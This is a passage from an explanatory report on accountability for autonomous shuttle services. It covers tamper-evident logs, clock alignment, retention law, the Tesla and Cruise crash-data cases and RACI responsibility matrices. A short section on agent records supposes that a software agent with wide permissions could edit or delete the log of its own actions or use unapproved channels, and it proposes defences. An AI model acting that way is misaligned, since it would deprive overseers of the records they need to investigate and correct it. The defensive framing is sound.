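Logging can also slow the system it records. ISO/IEC 24970 acknowledges this and requires the documentation to specify what happens when the log fails, for example because its memory is full. In a shuttle, logging must never delay braking. If the recorder fails during a trip, the shuttle can finish that trip, but the contract should forbid it from starting another.

Video of a city street also captures thousands of people who have nothing to do with an accident. Blurring faces protects their privacy but may remove evidence, such as whether the cyclist was looking at the shuttle. One compromise is to blur the random samples and keep unblurred video only for collisions and near misses, under the contract's access rules.

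A log of the supervisor's screen and every button he presses also lets a manager count his pauses and compare him with his colleagues. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues that record-keeping can itself have good effects, which organisations may need to support, or bad ones, which they may need to mitigate. A supervisor who expects every refusal to count against him may start approving more. The operating company should tell supervisors which data it collects and use the data only for safety reviews and investigations. It does not need to film their faces, since the ten fields already include what the screen displayed and how the supervisor responded.

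A log is of little use if nobody reads it, but spending a minute on each of the day's 180 requests would take a reviewer three hours. The company therefore has to decide which patterns to search for and who will do it. In the three weeks before the collision, the shuttles may repeatedly have reclassified a "fixed object" as a "cyclist" at the last moment, always at dusk and without hitting anyone. A weekly search for late reclassifications would have found this pattern in minutes if someone had been assigned to run it. That person would also have needed the authority to withdraw the update.

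## Keeping the records trustworthy and available after an accident

Suppose the weekly search had found the late reclassifications, and the maker replied that the operating company must have added them to the log after the collision. The operating company held the files and could have edited them. An investigator who receives a log from a party under suspicion needs a way to tell whether anyone has changed it. She also needs the log to have been preserved and someone to have a duty to hand it over.

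### Making an edit visible

A hash function calculates a short fingerprint from a file of any length. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

Fingerprinting each entry separately would not protect the log, because whoever edited an entry could simply calculate a new fingerprint for it. In a hash chain, each fingerprint therefore also covers the one before it:

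h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the entry and h_i is its fingerprint. Suppose someone changes "no warning sent" to "warning sent" in the second entry below to make it look as if the supervisor ignored a warning in November. The fingerprints are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original record | Original fingerprint | Recalculated after the edit |
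|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17:42:08.4, fixed object 6 metres ahead | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 17:42:08.5, no warning sent | a94b | 03d8 |
| 3 | 17:42:09.8, contact | 52f0 | e617 |
| 4 | 17:42:11.2, shuttle stationary | d83a | 9b25 |

If the editor leaves the stored fingerprints alone, anyone who recalculates them gets 03d8 where the file has a94b, and can see where the log was first changed. To hide the edit, he has to replace every fingerprint from the second entry to the end of the log, which a computer can do in seconds. The log is then consistent again, but its last fingerprint is 9b25 instead of d83a. If the city wrote down d83a on the evening of the collision, it can prove that the log has changed.

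The chain therefore protects the log only if someone the editor can't influence holds a recent fingerprint. A digital signature from a secure chip in the shuttle also helps, because it shows which recorder produced the entries. But the maker can sign a forged log if it controls the chip's secret key.

To check a single entry in a chain against the final fingerprint, a court needs all the entries that came after it. A hash tree avoids this. The recorder fingerprints each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and continues until one fingerprint, the root, covers every entry. With eight entries, a person can prove the third by supplying the fingerprints of the fourth entry, the first pair, and the last four entries together. The court combines these with the third entry's fingerprint in the right order and checks that the result equals the root.

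Each doubling of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. Proving one entry among 1,048,576 (2²⁰) takes 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. A shuttle that writes ten entries a second for 12 hours produces 432,000 a day, so 19 fingerprints are enough for a day's log. The operating company can give the court the entry about the cyclist without handing over a day of other people's journeys. The recorder should add a random number to each entry before fingerprinting it, because otherwise somebody could guess a short hidden entry such as "no warning sent" and confirm the guess.

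### What the fingerprints cannot show

A chain or tree protects whatever the recorder wrote, whether or not it is true. If the camera is dirty, the software mistakes a cyclist for a fixed object, or someone tampers with the recorder before it writes, the false entry still gets a valid fingerprint. The best check is a second source that the first cannot influence, such as a contact sensor with its own log or a shop camera at the junction.

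Investigators can detect a deletion in the middle of a log if its entries are numbered, and they can tell that the recorder stopped if it normally writes an entry every second. Neither method helps them notice information that the designers forgot to log, such as what the supervisor's screen showed.

The log is most vulnerable at its end. If someone cuts off the last 30 seconds, every remaining fingerprint is still correct, and the log appears to end just before the collision. The shuttles should therefore send their latest fingerprint and entry number to the city every ten seconds. Anyone who shortens the log later can then hide at most the last ten seconds before the recorder or connection stopped. The 4,320 fingerprints each shuttle sends per day, at 32 bytes each, add up to only about 138 kilobytes. The city can't learn anything about the video or the people in it from a fingerprint,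 so storing the fingerprints doesn't create a privacy problem.

A fingerprint can prove that a lost log existed, but the city cannot rebuild the log from it, so the contract also has to require copies in at least two places that no single company controls.

### Clocks that disagree

Entries in one chain have a fixed order, but an investigator also has to compare the shuttle's log with the control room's, and a small clock error can move a vehicle a long way. At 50 km/h, half a second corresponds to

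50 ÷ 3.6 × 0.5 = 6.9 m

which can put a car on the wrong side of a stop line. At the 15 km/h of the November turn, it is still 2.1 metres, more than the length of a bicycle.

Clocks drift apart unless something corrects them. One that gains 20 millionths of a second every second is 1.7 seconds fast after a day. To keep the error below 0.05 seconds, the shuttle has to correct its clock at least every 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes, for example using satellite time. The log should record each correction, because an unexplained jump in the times looks like tampering.

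If nobody corrected the clocks, the investigator can often work out the difference from messages that both sides logged. Suppose that the shuttle sent a message and the control room answered it:

| Event | Clock | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle sends message | Shuttle | 10.00 |
| Control room receives it | Control room | 12.15 |
| Control room replies | Control room | 12.20 |
| Shuttle receives reply | Shuttle | 10.35 |

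By these clocks, the message took 2.15 seconds and the reply took −1.85, which is impossible. If both really took equally long, the control room's clock is ahead by

(2.15 + 1.85) ÷ 2 = 2.00 s

and each message took 0.15 seconds. If one took longer than the other, the estimate could be off by up to 0.15 seconds either way. The investigator should carry that margin into her timeline. If a stop order seems to have reached the shuttle 0.1 seconds before contact, she can't say which came first.

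### Six months of logs and ten years of claims

The EU's AI Act requires providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so an investigator who arrives after seven months may find a description of how the logging worked but no logs.

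Injury claims can come much later. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the party liable for it. Her right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. If a shuttle delivered in January 2027 injures someone in January 2034, that person could sue until January 2037.

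Cost is a poor reason for deleting the decision data early. The five shuttles produce about 4 gigabytes a day, so ten years come to

4 × 365 × 10 = 14,600 GB

or 14.6 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. The selected video adds about 55 gigabytes a day, or 20 terabytes a year, and shows many more bystanders. The city could require ten years for decision data and for video of any collision, near miss or complaint, and six months for the remaining video. Data-protection law requires a justification for each period, so the company should write down why it needs ten years and keep supervisors' names in a separate file.

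The company must also stop automatic deletion as soon as an accident happens. It should not wait for a lawyer's letter, which may arrive after the records have been deleted.

### Who holds the data and who can demand it

After the November collision, the evidence would be in several places. The contract can settle access to it for the city and the two companies, but not for the cyclist, who has not signed it.

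| Holder | What it has | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Uploaded sensor files, software releases, test results | The operating company, if the purchase contract says so; a court; an authority with legal powers |
| Operating company | Control-room log and screen contents | The city, under its contract; a court; an authority with legal powers |
| Police | The seized shuttle and its computer | Courts and parties to a case, under national procedure |
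| City authority | Latest fingerprints and the licence file | Courts, and the public where information law allows |

For high-risk systems, the AI Act lets a competent authority demand the logs that the provider controls, but it gives an injured person no similar right. Under data-protection law, the cyclist can ask for personal data about herself, such as pictures of her on the road, but this would not include the dusk test results. The supervisor also needs access, so that his own expert can examine the same files if the company uses the log against him.

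### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph (100 km/h) while looking for a phone he had dropped, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked car, then struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was badly hurt. Her family sued Tesla three days before the second anniversary of the crash, and Angulo sued in August 2022. If Tesla had kept its data for only six months, it would have deleted the data about a year and a half before the family sued.

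The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) gives the best account of how Tesla handles crash data. After a crash, the car's computer packs its data into a file that Tesla calls a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla's system unpacks the file, distributes the contents across its servers and indexes them by computer and trip. Tesla can use these data to make a video of what the car's systems detected and commanded. According to a hacker interviewed in IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla’s Data Hoard*, the car deletes its own copy once the upload succeeds. Tesla then has the only copy that is easy to read.

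| Date | What happened to the snapshot |
|---|---|
| From May 2023 | The plaintiffs ask for crash data and the video. Tesla finds camera footage and diagnostic logs, but no snapshot under either identifier, and concludes that the car never sent one |
| May 2024 | Tesla tells the court that it has no further log data |
| August 2024 | The plaintiffs obtain the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol |
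| After 30 October 2024 | Their experts recover the full snapshot and discover that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash |

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to delete it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour, or at least to treat the car as defective without further proof. Bloom refused. She was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence, and the plaintiffs had the data three months before the trial. But she found that Tesla had been negligent in failing to locate the data, and ordered the company to pay the resulting legal and expert costs.

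A hacker who was confident he could recover the data took a less charitable view, telling The Washington Post, in an article carried by The Spokesman-Review, that to any reasonable person "it was obvious the data was there". He did not testify, and his opinion is not evidence of intent, but the plaintiffs' experts found the snapshot where he expected it.

The data settled some facts, but the jury still had to decide whether a car that detects an obstacle and carries on is defective. The plaintiffs said that the car's radar had detected the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet (107 metres) away, which at 62 mph is nearly four seconds before impact. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) agreed that the car had detected the vehicle, but said that it did so in a background mode that gathered data for future features and could not brake. Tesla also relied on data showing that McGee had his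 foot on the accelerator and his hands on the wheel, and that the car had given him one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds.

In August 2025, the jury attributed 33% of the fault to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Michigan Public, 2025). The total of about $243 million was roughly four times the $60 million for which the plaintiffs had offered to settle (Fortune, 2025). In earlier cases, Tesla had successfully put the full blame on drivers, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025).

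Tesla asked for a new trial, partly because the jury had heard so much about the missing data. By its account, three witnesses testified about nothing else. Bloom had ruled the missing data irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew of the defects. Nobody can tell how much this influenced the jury. In February 2026, Bloom upheld the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it. The case continues in the federal appeals court, where the plaintiffs defended the verdict in September (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*) and Tesla was still urging the court to vacate it in November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

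For the shuttles, the simplest protection against such a search is a signed receipt. When the maker's server accepts a crash file, it should return a receipt containing the file's fingerprint, and the shuttle should send a copy of that receipt to the city. If the maker later finds nothing, the receipt shows that its server accepted the file, so it should keep looking. The shuttle should also keep its own copy of the file until the operating company confirms that it has one.

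### What EU law adds

Bloom would not treat the car as defective merely because Tesla had produced the evidence late. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, is stricter with defendants who fail to produce evidence. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim against the maker of driving software without proving that anyone was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

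Article 9 helps her do that. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. For a shuttle maker, that could mean providing a readable timeline instead of millions of coded entries.

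Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the claimant still finds it excessively difficult to prove her case after disclosure, especially because the technology is complex, the court can presume a defect, the causal link or both. She then has to show only that the presumed defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

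The first presumption does not mention bad faith, so an honest but careless search could trigger it. National courts would decide whether a maker that finds the file late, but before trial, has "failed to disclose" it. Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a maker that deleted its logs after six months could say that it had nothing to disclose. The claimant could then argue that proof had become excessively difficult, but would be in a weaker position than if the logs existed.

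The directive mainly covers manufacturers and other suppliers of products, and it does not make a company liable merely for operating a shuttle. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault, including claims against users of AI. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and under certain conditions would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

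Access to the control-room log therefore still depends on national procedure and the contract. The cyclist in the example may not need the log, because the operating company must compensate her anyway, but the supervisor may need it badly if the company claims that he ignored a warning.

### Cruise and the report that left out the dragging

Even when a recording is complete and genuine, the authority may not learn from it what happened. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over.

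At the time, the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, required companies to report such a crash within one day of learning of it and again on the tenth day, describing what happened before, during and after it. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024) records that both of Cruise's reports, on 3 and 11 October, omitted what the taxi did after it first stopped. Cruise first reported the dragging on 3 November.

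In a call with NHTSA on the morning of 3 October, Cruise employees summarised the accident without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play the video, but technical problems kept the crucial part from playing. They gave NHTSA a copy the same day, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024). Cruise, summarising an outside law firm's findings, later explained that staff had meant to let the "video speak for itself" and expected officials to ask questions. Connection problems probably disrupted the video in three of the 3 October briefings.

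That explanation accounts for the call better than for the written reports, which did not depend on an internet connection. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to file regular safety reports for at least two years. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted providing a false record to influence the investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. The prosecutors can still pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years. California's regulator imposed another $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The three amounts total $2,112,500. When Cruise reviewed its older reports, it found four more that lacked necessary details, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

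A hash chain would not have helped, because nobody altered the video. The shuttle contract should instead require an accident report to list every movement of the vehicle until it comes to its final stop, with the logged time of each. Before the report goes to the city, someone who did not write it should check it against the log. The city should also watch the video for itself instead of waiting for a presentation.

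### Records of agents

When many software agents act together, there may be no equivalent of a video, so investigators have to rely on the agents' messages, tool use and any reasoning they wrote down. That reasoning, like a shuttle's stated reason for a manoeuvre, can suggest an explanation but does not prove it.

An agent with wide permissions could also change or delete the log of its own actions. The shuttle company should keep these logs where no agent has permission to edit them. It should also file digital fingerprints of the logs with the city, so that outside reviewers who receive the logs from the company can check that nobody has shortened them. If agents start using a channel that is not on an approved list, a named person should get an alert immediately.

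### A rehearsal against the clock

The four-hour incident-replay drill lets the operating company find most of these problems before anyone is hurt. At dusk, a tester moves a dummy cyclist towards a junction as a shuttle approaches, and films the scene with a camera set to satellite time. The shuttle brakes and nothing else happens. Three weeks later, the city gives an engineer who was not at the test the date, the street and the approximate time, but no shuttle number or file identifier.

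| Task | Minutes | The rehearsal fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Stop automatic deletion at both companies | 15 | Nobody on duty has the authority |
| Find and collect the files | 45 | A receipt exists for a file that nobody can find |
| Check the fingerprints against the city's | 15 | She misses a planted alteration |
| Align the clocks | 30 | Her times differ from the tester's film by more than 0.2 seconds |
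| Build a timeline of the shuttle and the control room | 60 | She cannot tell what was on the supervisor's screen |
| Run the stored pictures through the release that was driving | 45 | The release is missing or will not start |
| Answer the city's questions, citing an entry for each answer | 30 | An answer contradicts the film or has no entry behind it |

For the planted alteration, the city changes one entry in her copy of the shuttle's log and removes the last 20 seconds from her copy of the control room's log. She should detect both. If she finds the changed entry but not the missing ending, she checked that the control room's log was consistent but did not compare its end with the city's fingerprint.

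The questions should include one that cannot be answered from the records, such as whether the supervisor understood what he saw. The passing answer is "the records do not show this". An engineer who instead concludes that the supervisor noticed the cyclist because the camera view was open would make the same mistake in a real investigation, when the supervisor's job is at stake.

The first attempt may well take longer than four hours, for example because the only person with the password is on holiday or the maker's help desk requires a formal letter before releasing a file. The company should fix the cause and repeat the test with a different event. Once the service is several years old, the city should also pick an event from the service's first year, because the maker may have since replaced the software that opens the files.

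## Drawing up the responsibility matrix

The rehearsal fails at its first task if nobody on duty has the authority to stop automatic deletion. The operating company could find that gap with less effort by listing every safety decision in the service and who makes it. A RACI responsibility matrix records this with one row per decision, one column per role, and up to four letters in the cells.

### What the letters mean

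The definitions below follow *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018). The examples concern the decision to release a software update to road vehicles.

| Letter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R, responsible | Does the work; several people can share it | The duty manager, who installs the update overnight |
| A, accountable | Answers for the decision; only one person can hold this letter | The operating company's safety director |
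| C, consulted | Gives an opinion before the decision and can discuss it | The maker's test lead |
| I, informed | Learns of the decision afterwards | The supervisor |

A common variant, RASCI, adds an S for support, which marks someone who must help the responsible person. If the maker's help desk has an S for retrieving crash files, it must supply them, whereas with a C it would only have to give its opinion.

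In this scheme, "responsible" means only role responsibility. "Accountable" is also narrower than accountability in Bovens's sense, because a RACI row has no entry for the forum, the party to whom the accountable person must answer. The shuttle matrix therefore needs an extra column for the forum.

### One accountable person per row

If two people are accountable for an update, each can assume the other has read the test results, and blame the other after an accident. RACI avoids this by making only one person accountable for each decision.

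Some organisations break this rule on purpose. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) contains a matrix for governing software agents with two As in the row for putting a new policy into operation, because two people must sign. A second signature can catch a mistake, but it also makes it less clear who made the decision. The shuttle service can avoid this by splitting the row in two. The maker's release manager is accountable for releasing the update, and the operating company's safety director is accountable for putting it on the road. The update goes on the road only if both agree.

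The same matrix lets one of the two signatories impose an immediate restriction alone. This makes sense for the shuttles too, because a needless stop usually causes only a delay, while a hasty restart can injure someone.

The accountable person needs authority, information and resources. Without authority, she is what *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) calls "formally responsible but practically powerless". For example, *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes finance workplaces where an AI system had authority over decisions that employees had to explain to customers. The safety director also needs the dusk test results and enough technical knowledge to understand them. If she has no budget for replacement buses, she will hesitate to stop the shuttles.

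Accountability can also make people too careful. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites March and Olsen's observation that people who expect to be called to account become more cautious about change. A safety director who answers only for the updates she approves may therefore delay one that repairs a dangerous fault, so she should have to answer for delays too.

### Listing the decisions and the roles

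The company starts with the rows. It lists each point, from the service's design to its retirement, at which someone has to say yes or no. It then adds the types of incident that require a decision, such as an injury, a lost connection, or the discovery of a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, has a useful checklist: model design, data, validation, approval for deployment, operation, independent audit, incident response, redress for users and notification of the regulator. The shuttle company would have to extend redress to people outside the vehicle, since the cyclist was not a user.

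Each row should describe a decision that someone can make on a particular day, such as "stop the whole service". "Safety" is far too broad, and even "manage software updates" leaves unclear who can refuse one.

The columns have to cover every organisation involved. Yang and colleagues list the model provider, the hardware manufacturer, the system integrator, the deployer and the site operator. For the shuttles, the maker fills the first three roles and the operating company fills the other two. If the maker bought its cyclist-recognition software from another firm, that firm would need a column. The city needs one as well. Columns should show roles rather than people's names, and a separate list should show who holds each role on each shift.

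*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) recommends also considering each scenario's risk when allocating duties. For the riskiest decisions, the company should fill in the A first and check that its holder can actually say no. It can then add the Rs, and as few Cs and Is as possible.

### A matrix for the shuttle service

The matrix below covers eight decisions. The release manager and test lead work for the maker, the next four people for the operating company, and the licensing officer for the city. "R/A" means one person holds both letters.

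| Decision | Release manager | Test lead | Safety director | Duty manager | Supervisor | Log custodian | Licensing officer | A answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a software update | A | R | C | | | | I | Operating company |
| Put the update on the road | C | C | A | R | I | I | C | City |
| Let a stopped shuttle drive on | | | | I | R/A | | | Duty manager |
| Stop the whole service | I | I | I | R/A | R | | I | Safety director |
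| Resume the service | C | C | A | R | I | | C | City |
| Search the logs weekly for warning signs | I | C | A | | | R | I | City |
| Keep the company's logs after an accident | I | | I | R | | R/A | I | City |
| Notify the regulator of an injury | I | | A | R | | C | I | Regulator |

Before an update goes on the road, the safety director has to consult the test lead as well as the release manager. Had this rule been in place in November, she would have heard about the dusk results from the person who ran the tests, not only from a manager who wanted to release the software.

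Either the duty manager or the supervisor can stop the service. The row for stopping has no C (consulted) because asking for opinions would take time. The safety director has to consult the maker and the city before resuming the service.

The supervisor is accountable only for letting a stopped shuttle drive on. He has the cameras, authority and time to make that decision, and the acceptance test has measured how well he makes it. The log custodian checks the accident report against the log before it goes to the regulator, to prevent an omission like Cruise's.

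The row for keeping logs covers only the operating company's logs. Its log custodian cannot order the maker's staff to preserve a crash file, so the maker's files need a separate row, with an A at the maker. A full matrix would have several dozen rows. It would bind the maker only if the purchase contract included it, and until then the operating company could not hold the maker to the "Operating company" entry in the first row.

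### Checking rows and columns

Yang and colleagues propose a measure of whether the rows are complete:

C_acct = rows with at least one R and exactly one A ÷ all rows

The rows must include every safety-critical decision and type of incident. Suppose that in the company's first draft, both the release manager and the safety director had an A for putting an update on the road, and nobody had an R for the weekly log search. Six of the eight rows would pass:

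C_acct = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75

Yang and colleagues want a project to score 1 before it passes any safety-relevant stage. The company can reach that score by removing the extra A and assigning someone to the log search. The city should set the list of rows in advance, as with the log's required fields, so that the company cannot raise its score by deleting faulty rows.

The measure does not cover the columns, where other problems appear. The safety director holds four of the eight As, so she needs a deputy with the same powers when she is away. She also approves updates and is accountable for the search that could show she was wrong to approve them, so the log custodian should send the results to her and the city at the same time. If one person holds both R and A, nobody else has to agree, which is useful for an emergency stop but dangerous for releasing software. A role with a C in almost every row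 will slow everything down.

### A matrix that scores 1 and is still unsafe

Every row of the next matrix has one R and one A, so it scores 4 ÷ 4 = 1.

| Decision | R | A | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a shuttle before it hits someone | Supervisor | Supervisor | He watches each shuttle for at most 12 minutes an hour, and a hazard may leave him less than half a second |
| Put an update on the road | Duty manager | Safety director | The maker doesn't have to show her its test results |
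| Stop the whole service | Duty manager | Operations director | The duty manager needs his permission, and he goes home at five |
| Notify the regulator of an injury | Log custodian | Safety director | Nobody has to tell either of them that someone is hurt |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure shows only whether the assignments are unambiguous, not whether the people assigned will decide correctly. The first row is unambiguous, but it makes the supervisor a liability sink. The city could count a row only if the accountable person has the authority, information and resources to decide in time, which would lower the score from 1 to 0. Guideword analysis, which works through the ways an assignment could fail, is a more systematic way to find such faults.

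### Getting acceptance and keeping the matrix current

Each holder should accept the role in writing before the service opens. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes such a document in *Role-Level Accountability Contract*. It sets out what each person or organisation has to do. The shuttle company's version should also state what the holder can refuse, what information they will receive, who deputises for them, and when the role ends. A refusal to sign is also useful. If the supervisor won't accept the task of stopping shuttles before they hit someone, the company learns that the first row of the matrix is faulty.

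CSIRO warns that these contracts can become complex, and that people may feel confined to their own duties. In the worst case, the shuttles' log custodian could notice smoke on a camera and do nothing because stopping shuttles is not in her column. The contract should require anyone who sees an immediate danger to report it to the supervisor.

People can sign the matrix without understanding it. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) distinguishes between what people think their role is, what others expect them to do, and what they actually do. To check the first two, the company can ask the seven holders separately who has the final say in each of the eight decisions. Even if 49 of the 56 answers are right (88%), all seven holders could be wrong about who can stop the service. The rehearsals and logs show what people actually do.

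The three also stop matching over time, so they need to be realigned regularly. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) calls for organisations to draw up the matrix when they set a system's objectives and to review their accountability structures periodically during operation. The shuttle company shouldn't wait for the next review if someone who holds a responsibility leaves, a supplier changes, the maker alters what the software can do, or a near miss reveals that two people each thought the other was in charge.

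The company should keep every old version of the matrix with its dates and send a digital fingerprint of each to the city. Otherwise, someone could reassign accountability to another person after an accident. An investigator needs to know who was accountable on the day the company approved the update, which may be weeks before the collision.

### Whether software can be "responsible"

The driving software decides when to brake, so the company might want to give it a column and an R. *HADA* (2025) does this in its matrix for loan decisions, where automated services issue the decisions and record them for audit, while business managers still own the strategy. Giving the software an R is accurate, because software can have role responsibility. It also shows which tasks no person performs, which a matrix listing only people would hide.

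*Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* redefines R for machines as the entity whose actions caused an outcome. This helps an investigator find the component that failed. But R then means having caused a result instead of having a task, so nobody can fill it in before the accident. The paper also warns against stopping at the machine, since nobody can reasonably punish one.

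The practical objection to assigning software an R is that it can leave a row with no person doing the work. Suppose a program runs the weekly log search and has the only R. The row counts as complete if the company counts software, but nobody is assigned to notice when the program crashes. Assigning software an R also gives people an excuse. According to *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, people often blame the algorithm for a wrong decision, which plays down their own part in it.

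Cranefield and Oren see a larger role for software agents, which would explain their conduct to one another or to people, accept corrections and change their plans. Such an agent could be useful in the control room, for example by reporting why it had rerouted a shuttle. But they propose a research agenda, not a tested system, and the person who let the software choose routes would still need to give their own explanation.

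Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, analysed the writings of four experienced programmers who had adopted coding agents early, then surveyed other developers in 2026. They found that agents took part in much more of the work by 2026, but accountability was still fundamentally human. The evidence comes from four enthusiasts and an exploratory survey, and it doesn't concern safety-critical systems in particular, so it can't settle what a shuttle company should do.

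*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) offers a sensible compromise in which records can name an agent as having carried out a task, but only a person or institution can accept the remaining risk. The shuttle matrix could mark automated tasks with an X, which would not count towards the R that every row needs. For the weekly search, the program would get an X and the log custodian would keep her R, because she checks that the program ran and reads what it found.

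### Roles that laws and standards assign

In some industries, the parties are not entirely free to decide these assignments themselves. The four schemes below differ in what they attach to a named role and in how far they apply today.

| Scheme | Whom it names | What it attaches to the role | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, for road vehicles | Safety managers at the customer and the supplier | A written division of safety activities and of the information each side must supply | Voluntary standard; second edition dates from 2018 |
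| EU rules for airlines | One accountable manager per airline | Authority to ensure that the airline can pay for its operations and run them by the rules | In force |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160, for health software in England | Clinical safety officers | Oversight of risks to patients | 2018 versions apply; under review |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A self-driving entity, an operator and nominated individuals | Duties for vehicles, journeys and information | Passenger permits available; main scheme not yet operating |

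Under ISO 26262, a vehicle maker and its supplier write a development interface agreement, which is close to a RACI matrix that spans two companies. The standard mainly addresses malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. The November shuttle may have had no such malfunction, since its software just recognised cyclists poorly at dusk. Yang and colleagues point to ISO 21448 for hazards caused by such performance limits. An interface agreement confined to ISO 26262 could therefore leave out the work that failed. The agreement should cover both standards and state the edition of each, because ISO revises them.

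The aviation rule, in Regulation (EU) No 965/2012, ties accountability to the authority to spend money. A safety director who had to ask somebody else to pay for a repair would be a poor choice for accountable manager. The shuttle company could apply this principle by giving its director a reserve large enough to run replacement buses for a week, which she could spend without asking.

The two NHS standards divide the work at the same boundary as the shuttle contract. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. A manufacturer must have a clinical safety officer throughout development, and care organisations have such officers too. Care providers must "have regard to" the current standards, a weaker duty than having to comply. Legal changes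 that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers.

The revised standards do not exist yet. The consultation on them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. In 11 focus groups held beforehand, participants wanted to keep the requirements mandatory but found that they did not adequately cover AI or collaboration between organisations. A hospital that buys a diagnostic AI most needs to know who decides what in those two areas, so for now it should write its own matrix into the contract.

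The British vehicle law goes furthest in naming people. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised vehicle to have a self-driving entity at all times, with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally. A public register will identify that entity. For journeys without a driver, the Act lets the government license operators with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* includes keeping the vehicle roadworthy and dealing with breakdowns among the operators' tasks. The Act requires both self-driving entities and operators to be of good repute, financially sound and competent.

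The government can also require each body to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it supplies, though not for the driving itself. If the body gives false or misleading safety information, or withholds information it must provide, the nominated individual commits the same offence unless he or she proves that he or she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A nominated person at a company that reported an accident as Cruise did would have had a strong incentive to check the report against the video.

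The Act's definition of travelling "autonomously" also affects the supervisor's role, because a vehicle does not meet it if somebody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. Making the supervisor responsible for stopping shuttles before they hit anyone would therefore undermine the shuttle company's claim that the shuttles drive themselves. Having the supervisor decide whether stopped shuttles may drive on seems easier to reconcile with the definition.

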